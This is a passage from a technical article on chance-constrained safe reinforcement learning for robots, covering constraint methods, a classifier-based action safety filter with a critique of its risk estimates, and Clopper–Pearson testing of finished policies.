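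In most environments this gave about ten times as many violating samples without increasing the total number of samples. The critic's errors clustered more tightly around zero, and the method had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms compared and almost the highest return. However, the experiments measured violating steps per episode, so they do not establish a collision probability. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is limited to simulators because it relies on deliberate violations.

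### Gradients through a model

A program can also learn from near misses if it has equations for the robot's motion. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) replace the safe indicator at each step with a smooth function that rises from 0 to about 1 near the safety boundary. They multiply the function's values over the steps of a simulated run, average the products over many runs, and differentiate the average through the motion equations. Under mild conditions, this gradient approaches the true gradient of the probability that a run stays safe as a smoothing parameter τ goes to zero.

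The method still needs runs close to the boundary. In the paper's car-following test, the car had to stay more than 2 metres behind the one in front. The test used τ = 0.001, so the function makes nearly its whole transition within about a centimetre of that boundary. A larger τ would let more runs contribute to the gradient but make it less exact.

Peng and colleagues combine this gradient with a proportional-integral multiplier, similar to the PID control of Stooke and colleagues but without the derivative term. They also limit how fast the integral term's running sum grows, which matters when the safety limit is strict. If the required safe probability is 99.9%, a policy can fall short by as much as 0.999 but exceed the requirement by only 0.001. The sum can therefore grow up to about a thousand times faster than it shrinks, and an unsafe start leaves the policy overcautious for a long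 time. To prevent this, they stop adding to the sum while the shortfall is above 0.2 and add to it more slowly while the shortfall is between 0.05 and 0.2.

In the car-following test, the method met required safety probabilities of 90% and 99.9% over 40 steps, or four seconds. Fixed penalties missed both requirements. A plain multiplier roughly met them but oscillated at 90%. Learning was at least five times faster than with a model-free gradient from PPO.

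But the multiplier still depends on counted violations. Each update used 4,096 simulated runs, which would contain only about four violations if the rate were 1 in 1,000. Under other settings, with a required safe probability of 90%, the average safe probability ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%. Peng and colleagues call the worst case a 1.8% degradation, but its violation probability was 11.8%, above the permitted 10%.

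### Conditional value-at-risk and Cantelli's bound

Another approach is to limit a quantity that is easier to estimate, where the limit implies the chance constraint. The *value-at-risk* is the lowest cost that at most a fraction δ of episodes exceed, so P(C > d) ≤ δ is equivalent to a value-at-risk of at most d. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction δ of episodes. If this average is at most d, the chance constraint holds, because otherwise every episode in that fraction would cost more than d.

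CVaR measures how bad the worst episodes are but discards the rest. With δ = 1% and 100 episodes, the estimate depends largely on a single episode. Tangri and Calliess show that its relative variance grows as 1/(δN), so strict limits make it noisy, much as they do the indicator.

Their alternative uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance. For d > μ,

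P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and rearranging gives

μ + σ√((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d

The average cost must therefore stay below the limit by a certain number of standard deviations. This number is √99, or 9.95, for δ = 0.01 and about 316 for δ = 10⁻⁵. With d = 25 and σ = 2, the average cost can be at most 5.1 for δ = 0.01. Meeting δ = 10⁻⁵ is impossible at this σ, because even an average cost of zero would require σ to be below 0.08.

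The Cantelli test is so conservative that it can fail a robot that never exceeds its cost budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and a robot has a cost of 12 in a few episodes and zero in all others. Its true violation probability is zero, but at δ = 10⁻⁵ it fails the test if more than about 4 in every 100,000 episodes have a cost of 12.

Assuming a normal distribution would reduce the factors to 2.3 and 4.3, but the assumption can be badly wrong. In the PointGoal runs of Tangri and Calliess, a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation gave a violation probability about 30,000 times too low.

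Training with the Cantelli constraint also requires a way to assign the variance to individual steps. For undiscounted costs, Tangri and Calliess use the identity

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ)

where cₜ is the cost at step t and yₜ is the total before it. Three steps with a cost of 1 contribute 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 3² = 9. A critic can learn these contributions as long as its input includes yₜ.

They built this into a version of Constrained Policy Optimization called Canary and tested it on their own reimplementation of PointGoal1. The constraint allowed at most 2% of episodes to cost more than 100. The results are averages over the second half of training, with 30 seeds per method:

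| Method | Quantity it limits | Violation probability | Seeds within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| CPPO | CVaR | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Canary | Cantelli bound | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability, but CVaR-CPO kept just as many seeds within the limit and earned 60% more reward. Both earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward. The Cantelli constraint pushed Canary's policy toward safer behavior, but none of the runs on this task satisfied it at convergence, so the inequality did not guarantee the low violation probability.

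A cost limit of 100 and a risk limit of 2% are also far from one collision in 100,000 actions. The relative variance of the Cantelli estimate scales as 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost, so the estimate has an advantage only if many episodes have some cost without breaking the limit. If cost records only whether a collision happened, f equals the collision probability, and with d = 1 the Cantelli condition reduces to P(collision) ≤ δ. The estimate is then fully subject to the scarcity of collisions again. A cost for coming close to a hazard would avoid this problem, but the limit would then apply to closeness, and the designer would have to show what that implies for collisions.

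### When a coin toss beats a fixed choice

A chance constraint can make acting at random worthwhile. Suppose a short route takes 20 seconds and has a 20% collision probability, while a long route takes 30 seconds and has none. With a risk limit of 10%, a deterministic policy has to take the long route. A policy that chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin has a collision probability of exactly 10% and an average travel time of 25 seconds.

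Shen and colleagues' flipping-based policy applies this idea throughout an episode. In each state, it flips a biased coin to choose between two candidate actions, and both the actions and the bias depend on the state. Shen and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy for their chance-constrained problem has this form, so two candidates per state are enough.

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a simulated warehouse, where a robot could either drive through a zone in which people pick goods or take a long detour. The method plans with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and adds −λ log(1 − p) to the length of each move, where p is the estimated probability of contact on that move. Along a route, the added terms sum to −λ times the log of the estimated probability of completing it without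 contact. After each episode, λ rises if there was contact and falls slightly if there was none.

No deterministic route had a contact rate near 15%, so at some budgets the best deterministic policy had to take a much longer and safer route. The learner alternated between routes from one episode to the next and did better than the deterministic policy at budgets of 20% and 10%. In the reported comparison, its expected cost was 25.49, against 29.35 for the deterministic policy.

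Such a policy meets the limit only on average over its random choices. In the two-route example, every robot sent down the short route has a 20% chance of a collision, which may be unacceptable to the people near it. Arief and colleagues' mixture also comes from changes in λ during training, so anyone who stopped training and deployed the latest route would lose the mixture and might exceed the limit.

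### Requested and realized rates

The August 2026 warehouse study also compared its contact-rate budgets with the actual contact rates. As the budget fell from 30% to 2%, the mean contact rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1%, and the expected cost of a trip rose from 22.41 to 33.99. Without a constraint, the contact rate was 30.7%. The mean rate stayed within each budget, but at intermediate budgets some of the ten test instances could exceed it. The largest budget is 15 times the smallest, although Arief and colleagues say their budgets span two orders of magnitude.

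In October 2026, Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reported a similar comparison for a simulated spacecraft that photographs a satellite. The policy chooses among 100 camera positions, 50 metres from the target. A transfer between positions counts as a violation if the spacecraft comes within 30 metres of the target's centre, which can happen because of navigation and thrust errors. They trained a separate policy for each budget, using PPO, the violation indicator and a PID multiplier:

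| Budget per transfer | Realized rate per transfer | Transfers per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.52% | 23.2 |
| 2% | 0.47% | 24.7 |
| 5% | 1.90% | 27.7 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 32.1 |
| 20% | 13.28% | 32.1 |

Every policy stayed within its budget and photographed about 98% of the visible surface. However, the realized collision rate ranged from about a quarter to two thirds of the budget, and the 1% and 2% budgets gave practically the same result. The budget worked as a ceiling on the collision rate but was a poor predictor of it. Part of the gap may come from the evaluation, which used a deterministic version of a policy trained with randomly sampled actions. The 1% and 10% budgets also had only one training seed each.

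These violation rates are per transfer, so the risk over a whole inspection is higher. If transfers are independent, an inspection of 23 transfers has about an 11% chance of at least one violation at a rate of 0.52%, and about a 96% chance at 13.28%.

Carer and Abdin also compared the policy with a simple planner that kept an extra 5-metre margin. The planner's violation rate was 1.14%, compared with 0.47% for the learned policy at the 2% budget. But the planner used less fuel and needed only 19 transfers. Carer and Abdin did not report results for a wider margin.

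The indicator worked in this study because violations were common. The untrained policy violated the limit in about a third of transfers, and even at a 1% rate, each training batch of 1,024 transfers would contain about ten violations. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, only about one batch in a hundred would contain any.

### Robust safe gradient flow

The methods above can exceed the limit during training, sometimes by a lot. *Robust safe gradient flow* restricts each policy update so that a safe policy stays safe. In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended its theory to chance constraints and to biased estimates such as PPO's.

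Let V be the collision probability minus δ, so that V ≤ 0 means the policy is within the limit. The method picks the update direction ξ that is closest to the reward gradient and satisfies

αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where α and β are positive constants. The middle term is the rate at which V changes in direction ξ. With α = 1 and V = −0.02, the update may raise V at a rate of at most 0.02, and this allowance shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the limit. If V is positive, the update has to lower it.

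The squared term allows for curvature. If ∇V changes at a rate of at most L, a step of size h gives

V(θ + hξ) ≤ V + h∇V·ξ + (Lh²/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ (1 − αh)V

as long as h is no larger than β/L. If h is also below 1/α, a policy within the limit stays within it, and an unsafe policy moves closer to it at every update.

This argument requires exact values of V and its gradient. When these are estimated, Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker result for a fixed number of updates. With high probability, a policy that starts safe never exceeds the limit by more than a margin c, and if a policy starts unsafe, the amount by which it exceeds the limit decays towards c. The margin combines the bias of the estimates with their sampling error. The proof assumes that the estimates are bounded, the steps are small, and an allowed direction exists at every update.

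The formula requires a lot of data. For 1,000 training updates, a 5% acceptable chance of failure over all of them, and a sampling error of at most 0.001 in the collision probability, it requires about 23 million episodes per update. A second condition, for the gradient, requires more episodes as the number of policy parameters grows. A designer can lower the risk limit by c to make up for the margin, but only if c is smaller than that limit.

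A second theorem adds the assumptions that the parameters stay in a bounded region and that the update condition can always be met with some margin. Some subsequence of the policies then approaches a point that nearly satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. The theorem does not guarantee that the last policy is such a point.

The robot experiments used far fewer episodes than the theory requires. The per-step cost included a small credit for each safe step, which grew with the distance from the safety boundary, so the method could also learn from episodes without violations. In a simulated squatting task with five seeds, the method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at nearly the same reward. Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well.

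### Choosing a method

A good first step is to multiply the risk limit by the number of episodes in a batch, which gives the expected number of collisions per batch for a policy at the limit. If that number is ten or more, the indicator with a proportional-integral multiplier is probably the best choice, because it targets the collision probability directly and needs no model. For PointGoal1 with a limit of 1% per episode, reaching ten expected collisions takes batches of about 1,000 episodes, or a million actions, which requires a lot of computation but is feasible in a fast simulator.

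With smaller batches or stricter limits, training needs information from episodes without collisions. If the designer has differentiable equations of motion, the smoothed gradient of Peng and colleagues can provide it. Otherwise, the practical option is to add a cost for coming close to hazards. CVaR or Cantelli's bound can control the tail of that cost at limits of a few per cent, but at 10⁻⁵ Cantelli's factor of 316 rules out almost any useful policy. In either case, a second policy trained to find violations can improve the critic, provided that training is done in simulation.

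Robust safe gradient flow makes most sense when training itself must be safe and a safe starting policy is available. Randomizing is useful when the robot has only a few distinct options and the operator accepts a limit that holds on average over the random choices.

At a limit of 1 collision per 100,000 episodes, each update would need a billion actions to yield ten collisions. It is probably more realistic to train the policy to a limit of around 1% and try to get the remaining 1,000-fold reduction from a filter that rejects risky actions while the robot runs.

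## Filtering actions with a conservatively tested safety classifier

Kim and colleagues add a safety filter to an ordinary PPO or PPO-Lagrangian policy that already works reasonably well. They train a second neural network, the *safety classifier*, to tell actions that lead into a hazard from those that do not. The robot may take an action only if the classifier accepts it and the estimated risk of accepted actions is within the risk limit; otherwise it brakes.

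Rejecting actions that look dangerous is an old idea. The new part is the risk estimate, which is based on millions of labelled examples, tends to overestimate the danger, and is supported by a theorem.

### One step of the filtered robot

1. The policy reads the observation, a list of 60 numbers, and returns a normal distribution over the two controls, driving and turning.
2. The program lays out a grid of candidate actions. It combines full force forwards or backwards with turning speeds from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.016, which makes about 250 candidates.
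3. The classifier takes the observation together with each candidate and returns two scores, called *logits*, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The higher score decides the label.
4. The program looks up the estimated probability that an action labelled safe is really unsafe, meaning that it leads into a hazard within 60 actions. If this probability is within the risk limit, the candidates labelled safe stay in play.
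5. The program draws one of the remaining actions from the policy's distribution, so actions that the policy favours stay more likely.
6. If no candidate remains, or if the distance sensor shows that the robot is already in a hazard, the robot takes the *default action*, maximum braking.

An optimized version of the filtered PPO policy took about 3.5 milliseconds per action, against 1.8 for plain PPO.

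During evaluation, the program calculates the probability in step 4 once, before the robot starts to move, and uses it for every accepted action. A turn on open floor and a turn that skims a hazard get the same probability if the classifier accepts both. The risk limit therefore applies to accepted actions as a group, and some of them can be much riskier than the limit.

### Error rates from labelled records

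The usual way to measure a classifier's error rate is to run it on examples with known answers. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) did this with 11,108 labelled samples for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The study recorded the results in a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each estimate. Dividing an entry by its row total gives the probability of that estimate in that state.

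For the robot, the table has only two rows and two columns, which Kim and colleagues fill from their internal test data. They ran the pretrained policy in the simulator and considered every tenth step for recording. Each record holds the observation, the action and a safe or unsafe label. Collecting the 10 million records, half of them unsafe, took 300 to 400 million actions with PPO. Since one collision makes up to 60 earlier steps unsafe, it contributes about six records, so the 5 million unsafe records come from roughly 830,000 collisions.

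The table gives the probability that the classifier accepts an action of known safety. The filter needs the reverse, the probability that an accepted action is unsafe, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(unsafe | accepted) = p(accepted | unsafe) × π / [p(accepted | unsafe) × π + p(accepted | safe) × (1 − π)]

Here π is the *prior*, the share of all proposed actions that are unsafe, whatever the classifier's output. The result is the *posterior*. The user has to supply the prior because the internal test data is artificially split evenly between safe and unsafe actions.

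Kim and colleagues also train the classifier on these records. They penalize the posterior itself, whereas most classifiers learn by matching each example's label as closely as possible. The penalty is 3 × ln(posterior / risk limit) when the posterior is above the limit and zero otherwise. Two smaller terms encourage the classifier to accept more actions. A count of accepted records has no useful gradient, so the program calculates how the penalty would change if an entry in the table went up or down by one, then adjusts the logits of the individual records accordingly.

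Training thus lowers the error count on the same records used to estimate the error rates, and that count can easily fall further than the true error rate does.

### Counting with a margin

Kim and colleagues try to correct for this with a margin, ξ. The program counts the accepted records twice. It adds ξ to each record's "safe" logit for the upper count and subtracts ξ for the lower count, then compares the result with the "unsafe" logit. With ξ = 0.01, a record with a "safe" logit of 2.304 and an "unsafe" logit of 2.300 is in the upper count but not the lower one. Dividing each count by the number of records with that true label gives two acceptance rates, p^+ξ and p^−ξ.

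The conservative posterior puts the upper rate on top and the lower rates underneath:

p^ξ(unsafe | accepted) = p^+ξ(accepted | unsafe) × π / [p^−ξ(accepted | unsafe) × π + p^−ξ(accepted | safe) × (1 − π)]

The conservative estimate can never be lower than the plain estimate, because it counts as errors the unsafe records that the classifier only just rejects and leaves out the safe records that the classifier only just accepts.

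Take an invented classifier with 5 million records of each kind. Under the margin it accepts 80% of the safe records and 50 of the unsafe ones. The upper error rate is 50 / 5,000,000 = 10⁻⁵, and the lower acceptance rate for safe actions is 0.8. (The first term in the denominator is too small to matter.) With a prior of 50%, the posterior is

10⁻⁵ × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵

which narrowly misses a risk limit of 10⁻⁵. The same classifier passes comfortably if only 15% of proposals are unsafe:

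| Prior share of unsafe actions | Conservative posterior | Within a limit of 10⁻⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | yes |
| 9% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| 15% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | no |
| 85% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | no |

The classifier meets the limit only if the prior is below about 44%, even though it makes the same errors on the same records whatever the prior is.

### The printed priors

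Kim and colleagues used a prior of 50% for training but different priors for evaluation. Their appendix lists the evaluation priors in parts per thousand, as (safe, unsafe), with (150, 850) for PPO, (90, 910) for PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 1.5, and (30, 970) for PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 0.5. Taken literally, these priors mean that 85% of ordinary PPO's actions lead to a collision within 60 steps and that tightening the cost limit makes the robot more dangerous.

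The order is almost certainly reversed. If 300 to 400 million actions, sampled every tenth step, yielded 5 million unsafe records, then about 13% to 17% of the sampled steps were unsafe. The PPO-Lagrangian figures are even clearer evidence. In this version of the task, a cost of 1.5 per epoch means 1.5 collisions per 1,000 actions. With 60 unsafe actions per collision, that makes 90 unsafe actions per 1,000. The same calculation for a cost limit of 0.5 gives 30. The appendix lists these same two numbers under the safe label.

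The correct priors are therefore 15%, 9% and 3%. If the evaluation code used the printed order, the filter was stricter than intended, and the posterior for PPO would have been about 32 times too high. If only the text is wrong, the filter used the lower posteriors in the table.

Even a prior of 15% describes the policy without a filter. The right prior is the share of unsafe proposals in the states that the filtered robot visits, which could be higher or lower. A robot that keeps away from hazards may propose fewer unsafe actions, but one that brakes at the edge of a hazard and stays there will keep proposing actions where many of them are dangerous.

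### Moving the limit without retraining

An unadjusted filter either allows every action the classifier accepts or allows none, because the posterior is the same for all of them. At a prior of 50%, the hypothetical classifier has a posterior of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. This exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁵, so under that limit the robot would only brake. Under a limit of 10⁻³, the filter would reject many actions that the operator was willing to allow.

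*Bias correction* fixes this by adding a constant to the "safe" logit of every input. The program runs the classifier on all the internal test data and compares the posterior with the risk limit. It raises the constant a little if the posterior is below the limit, so that the classifier accepts more, and lowers it if the posterior is above. It repeats this until the two values roughly agree, then saves the constant for use on the robot. In the example, a lower constant might cut the accepted unsafe records from 50 to 32 and the accepted safe records from 80% to 64%, bringing the posterior to exactly 10⁻⁵.

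Kim and colleagues trained the robot's classifier for a limit of 10⁻⁴ and evaluated it at limits of 10⁻⁵ and above. They note that performance in their language experiment can suffer when the new limit differs greatly from the training limit.

The procedure also makes the prior more important, because it moves the posterior to the risk limit and leaves no margin. Suppose the operator enters a prior of 15% when half of the proposals are unsafe. The program would set the posterior to 10⁻⁵, but the real risk of an accepted action would be about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵.

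### Why the true error rates should lie between the two counts

Theorem 1 in the paper of Kim and colleagues states that

p^−ξ ≤ p* ≤ p^+ξ

where p* is the true probability that the classifier accepts a new input with a given label. It follows that the conservative posterior is at least as high as the true one, provided that the prior is right. The theorem has two main conditions.

The first concerns coverage. Let ω₁, …, ωₙ be the records with one label, P the true distribution of inputs with that label, and B(ωᵢ, ζ) the set of inputs within a distance ζ of record i. The records are *ζ-informative* if, for every subset X of them,

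P(union of B(ωᵢ, ζ) over all i in X) ≥ |X| / n

So for any 30% of the records, the inputs within ζ of them must have a total probability of at least 30%. An almost equivalent condition is that the distribution can be divided into n equally probable shares, one per record, with every part of a share within ζ of its record.

The second condition is smoothness. If two inputs are less than ζ apart, their logits must be within ξ of each other.

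The proof combines smoothness and coverage. If the classifier accepts an unsafe record even with the margin counted against it, then by smoothness it also accepts every input within ζ of that record, because their logits are nearly the same. By coverage, the neighbourhoods of all such records together have at least as much probability as the records' share of the total, so the true acceptance rate is at least that share, p^−ξ. The same argument applied to the records that the classifier firmly rejects shows that the true rejection rate is at least their share. The true acceptance rate is therefore at most 1 minus that share, which is p^+ξ.

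The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was produced. It requires coverage to hold for every subset at once, including whichever subset training favoured, so it applies equally to a classifier trained on the records. This answers the objection that the classifier has already seen the data, as long as the conditions hold. The theorem also covers bias correction, because adding a constant to the logits doesn't affect smoothness.

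Kim and colleagues also prove that a random sample eventually becomes ζ-informative for any ζ above zero if the possible inputs form a connected set. This can fail if the inputs form two distant clusters, each with probability 50%. If 51 of 100 sampled records fall in the first cluster, their neighbourhoods contain only 50% of the probability, so the sample is not ζ-informative. The result does not give the number of records needed for a given ζ.

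### Do the conditions hold for the robot?

Kim and colleagues write that ξ can be tuned to limit overfitting without hurting performance much, and that the resulting value may be smaller than the theory requires. They used ξ = 0.01 for the robot.

A rough calculation suggests that the robot's 5 million records per label are far too few to cover the classifier's input space, which has 62 dimensions (60 for the observation and two for the action). Suppose the "safe" logit differs by 1 between clearly safe and clearly dangerous inputs. Smoothness limits the change to at most 0.01 over a distance of ζ, so these inputs are at least 100ζ apart, and ζ can be at most about a hundredth of the width of the input space. Covering a ball-shaped space in d dimensions with balls of radius ζ therefore takes at least 50ᵈ balls. That is 125,000 in three dimensions and 6.25 million in four, which already exceeds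 the number of records per label.

The robot's 62-dimensional inputs really vary along only about two dozen dimensions, which cover its motion and the relative positions of eight hazards, a vase and a goal, but this is still far more than three. Making ξ larger doesn't help much, because a margin as wide as the differences between logits would leave hardly any action firmly accepted. It's hard to see how any useful value of ξ could satisfy the theorem on this task.

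The bounds may still be correct, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A classifier that has learned a simple rule about nearby hazards could have nearly the same error rate on new inputs as on old ones. But then the evidence for the safety estimate is empirical, and the theorem is only a reason to use a margin.

### Using the same records twice

Without the theorem, the usual objection to using data that were not held out applies. Training lowered the error count on these records, the bias-correction constant was chosen using them, and the final posterior is computed from them too.

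Kim and colleagues respond that the margin keeps overfitting under control. A classifier can't lower its error count by moving an unsafe record just over the decision boundary, because a record within the margin still counts as an error. This rules out the easiest form of overfitting, but the network can still fit a record firmly on the correct side while misclassifying similar new cases.

Their own experiments show some caution on this point. One of them is a production planning task, in which a program decides how much of four products to make from the last 24 hours of demand. It should stop making a product when demand is low. Here Kim and colleagues used four separate years of hourly data:

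| Year | Use |
|---|---|
| 2020 | training data |
| 2021 | internal test data during training |
| 2022 | internal test data for the final risk estimate |
| 2023 | validation |

They explain that a year of internal test data was too little for conservative testing with a reasonable ξ to overcome the leakage completely. In their language experiment, where the classifier judges whether a chatbot's candidate answers are harmful, they also calculated the final posterior on a separate part of the internal test data. They report that the share of violations stayed below the risk limit in both experiments.

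The robot is therefore the only one of the three cases in which the final risk estimate comes from the records used in training. The implied reason is that 10 million records are enough. But a year has 8,760 hours and the planner's input has 24 dimensions, so by the theory's own measure the robot's records are probably the sparser of the two sets. Spread evenly over a grid, 8,760 records would allow about 1.5 divisions per axis in 24 dimensions, and 10 million would allow 1.3 in 62. (Both comparisons ignore the fact that real inputs occupy fewer dimensions, so they are only a rough guide.)

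*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the more conventional approach, also for language models. It follows the *Seldonian framework*, a class of algorithms that return a model only with a high-confidence guarantee. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the other for a safety test, which calculates an upper confidence bound on the expected harmfulness of the model's answers. If the bound is above the permitted level, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The test data have no influence on the candidate, so the bound doesn't depend on how smooth the model is or how densely the data cover the space. The disadvantages are that less data remains for training and that the user may get no model.

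The same split would have been easy for the robot, since a simulator can generate new records as needed. It would also have made the guarantee only slightly less strict. If the classifier accepted 50 of 5 million fresh, independent unsafe records, the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 63 in 5 million. Records from the same collision are not independent, so the margin would have to be larger, but treating each collision as a single unit would solve that.

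### How the filter changes the risk it estimates

Even with a fresh set of records, the error rates may not hold once the filter is in use. They describe situations that arose while the old policy was collecting data, and a robot that avoids some actions ends up in different situations.

In the invented example, suppose that one unsafe record in 1,000 comes from a narrow gap between hazards, and that the classifier accepts 1% of the unsafe actions there but none elsewhere. It then accepts 50 of the 5,000 gap records, the same total as before. Now suppose that the filter blocks the more direct routes and the robot uses the gaps more often, so that one unsafe proposal in 10 comes from a gap. The classifier and the records are the same, but the error rate rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and the posterior at a prior of 50% rises from 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.25 × 10⁻³.

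Kim and colleagues partly allow for this by replacing the oldest records with new ones during training, so the data follow the changing policy. However, the main training run lasted 30 million actions, so if the program still kept at most one record for every ten actions, it could replace at most 3 million of the 10 million records.

The filter also has many chances to make a mistake in each state. An internal test record contains only the action that the old policy took, but the filter judges about 250 candidates. If all of them are unsafe, the robot should brake, and a single wrong acceptance prevents this. With an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per candidate and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 0.25%, or 250 times the per-candidate rate. Errors on similar actions are surely correlated, so the real factor must be much smaller. But when every candidate is unsafe,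 the policy can choose only from actions that the classifier wrongly accepted, which makes the filter less safe in those states.

However, the posterior probably overstates the risk of many actions labeled "unsafe". The labels come from runs in which the old policy chose all the later actions without a filter. A filtered robot gets another chance to avoid the hazard at every step, so many of these actions are probably harmless for it.

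Finally, the risk limit applies only to accepted actions, not to the default action. Kim and colleagues also leave out every step on which the robot took the default action when they measure how often the constraint fails. A fast-moving robot can still slide into a hazard with its brakes fully on. A count of all collisions includes such cases, which is one reason to give it more weight than the posterior.

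### The scaling law

Kim and colleagues present their last theoretical result as the first scaling law in AI safety research. It relates the number of internal test records to the errors of the classifier. Let α be the highest acceptable error rate, both for accepting unsafe actions and for rejecting safe ones. The expected number of records N that this requires satisfies

N ≤ A × α^(−2d)

where A is a constant and d is the dimension of the input.

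The proof uses a simple classifier that accepts every input within a distance ζ of a safe record. If the records leave no gaps wider than ζ, this classifier can be wrong only near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. By assumption, the probability of landing in that layer is at most proportional to ζ, so halving the error means halving ζ. The rest of the proof is about how long random sampling takes to fill the space. The number of small balls needed to cover the space and the average wait for a record to land in any given ball both grow as ζ^(−d). Multiplying the two gives the exponent of −2d.

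The observation's 60 dimensions alone make this bound enormous. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, and by 2¹²⁴ when the action's two dimensions are included. No one will ever collect that much data, so the law gives no practical guarantee for the robot.

This bound is only an upper limit on N, and the true requirement could be far smaller. The bound can also be tightened, because the proof adds up the waiting times as if the balls had to fill one after another, when each new record can fill any of them. A standard argument for this kind of collecting problem replaces one of the two factors of ζ^(−d) with a logarithm, which roughly halves the exponent. Halving the error then multiplies the bound by about 2⁶², or 5 × 10¹⁸, in 62 dimensions, and by about 70 million if the robot's inputs effectively have 26 dimensions. A trained network can need even less data if danger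 depends mainly on the robot's speed and the nearest few hazards.

The law also assumes that each combination of observation and action is either always safe or always unsafe. The robot's labels don't satisfy this, because they depend on up to 59 later actions that the policy draws at random. The same turn in the same place can lead to a collision in one run and not in the next, so no amount of data would bring the classifier's error to zero.

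To test the law, Kim and colleagues trained the system with ten amounts of internal test data, from 10,000 to 10 million records. They scored each version by its reward minus its collision cost in decibels, so a tenfold drop in collisions is worth 10 points of reward. The score improved with more records.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Kim and colleagues also changed the margin ξ. They set it to 100,000 divided by the number of records, so it fell from 10 in the smallest run to 0.01 in the largest. With a margin of 10, the classifier has to separate the logits very widely before an acceptance counts, which could limit the results of the small runs regardless of how much the classifier had learned. The theory doesn't justify such a steep reduction. In 62 dimensions, a thousand times as many records would reduce the covering distance ζ by only about 11%,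 and for a given network the required ξ would shrink by a similar amount. Repeating the ten runs with a fixed ξ would show how much of the improvement came from the data.

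## Testing a finished policy on fresh episodes

Testing a finished policy on fresh episodes is like flipping a biased coin, since each episode is either a failure or a success. The number of failures gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The calculation uses only these outcomes, so it works equally well for a neural network, a network with a safety filter, or a hand-written controller. It also doesn't require the smoothness and coverage conditions of Kim and colleagues' classifier theorem.

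The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the policy. This includes any filter and its thresholds, the default action, and the running averages that many programs use to rescale observations. If the deployed policy will sample its actions at random, it has to do so in the test as well.
2. Define failure, so that every episode counts as either a failure or a success.
3. Fix the risk limit p, the confidence level 1 − α and the number of episodes n. Together they determine how many failures the policy may have.
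4. Run n held-out episodes, each from a new random start.
5. Count the failures, k, and compute the upper confidence bound.
6. Accept the policy if the bound is at or below the risk limit, and reject it otherwise.

The first three steps have to come before the first test episode, because someone who has seen the results can adjust the definition of failure or the number of episodes until the policy passes.

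The episodes also have to be independent. This is easy in a simulator that draws a new layout and new random numbers at every reset. Actions within an episode are not independent, so the sample size is the number of episodes.

### From a failure count to an upper bound

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard bound in 1934. If the failure probability were q, the chance of at most k failures in n episodes would be

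F(k; q) = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j episodes fail. This chance falls as q rises, because a worse policy is less likely to have so few failures. The one-sided *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the largest q for which the chance is still at least α.

For example, suppose a robot fails once in 473 episodes and α is 0.05. At q = 1%, the chance of at most one failure is

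0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² = 0.0086 + 0.0412 = 0.0498

This is just under 5%, so the upper bound is just under 1%. The bound is a quantile of the beta distribution, which SciPy computes with `beta.ppf(1 - alpha, k + 1, n - k)`.

To prove that the bound has the stated confidence, let q be the true failure probability, and let k* be the smallest count for which F(k*; q) is at least α. The bound falls below q only if the test produces fewer than k* failures, and by the definition of k*, the probability of that is less than α. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) give this proof for robot policies in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They also prove that the test in step 6 accepts a policy above the risk limit with probability at most α.

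The bound is often more cautious than necessary because failures come in whole numbers. For example, with 299 episodes and α = 0.05, the lowest possible bound is 0.997%. If a policy's true failure rate is 0.5%, the bound is therefore always above it, although the procedure guarantees this with only 95% probability.

### No failures, and the rule of three

If the policy has no failures, F(0; q) is simply (1 − q)ⁿ, and the bound is 1 − α^(1/n). For this to be at or below the risk limit p, the number of episodes has to satisfy

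n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| Risk limit per episode | Clean episodes for 95% confidence | Clean episodes for 99% confidence | Actions for 95%, at 1,000 per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 299,000 |
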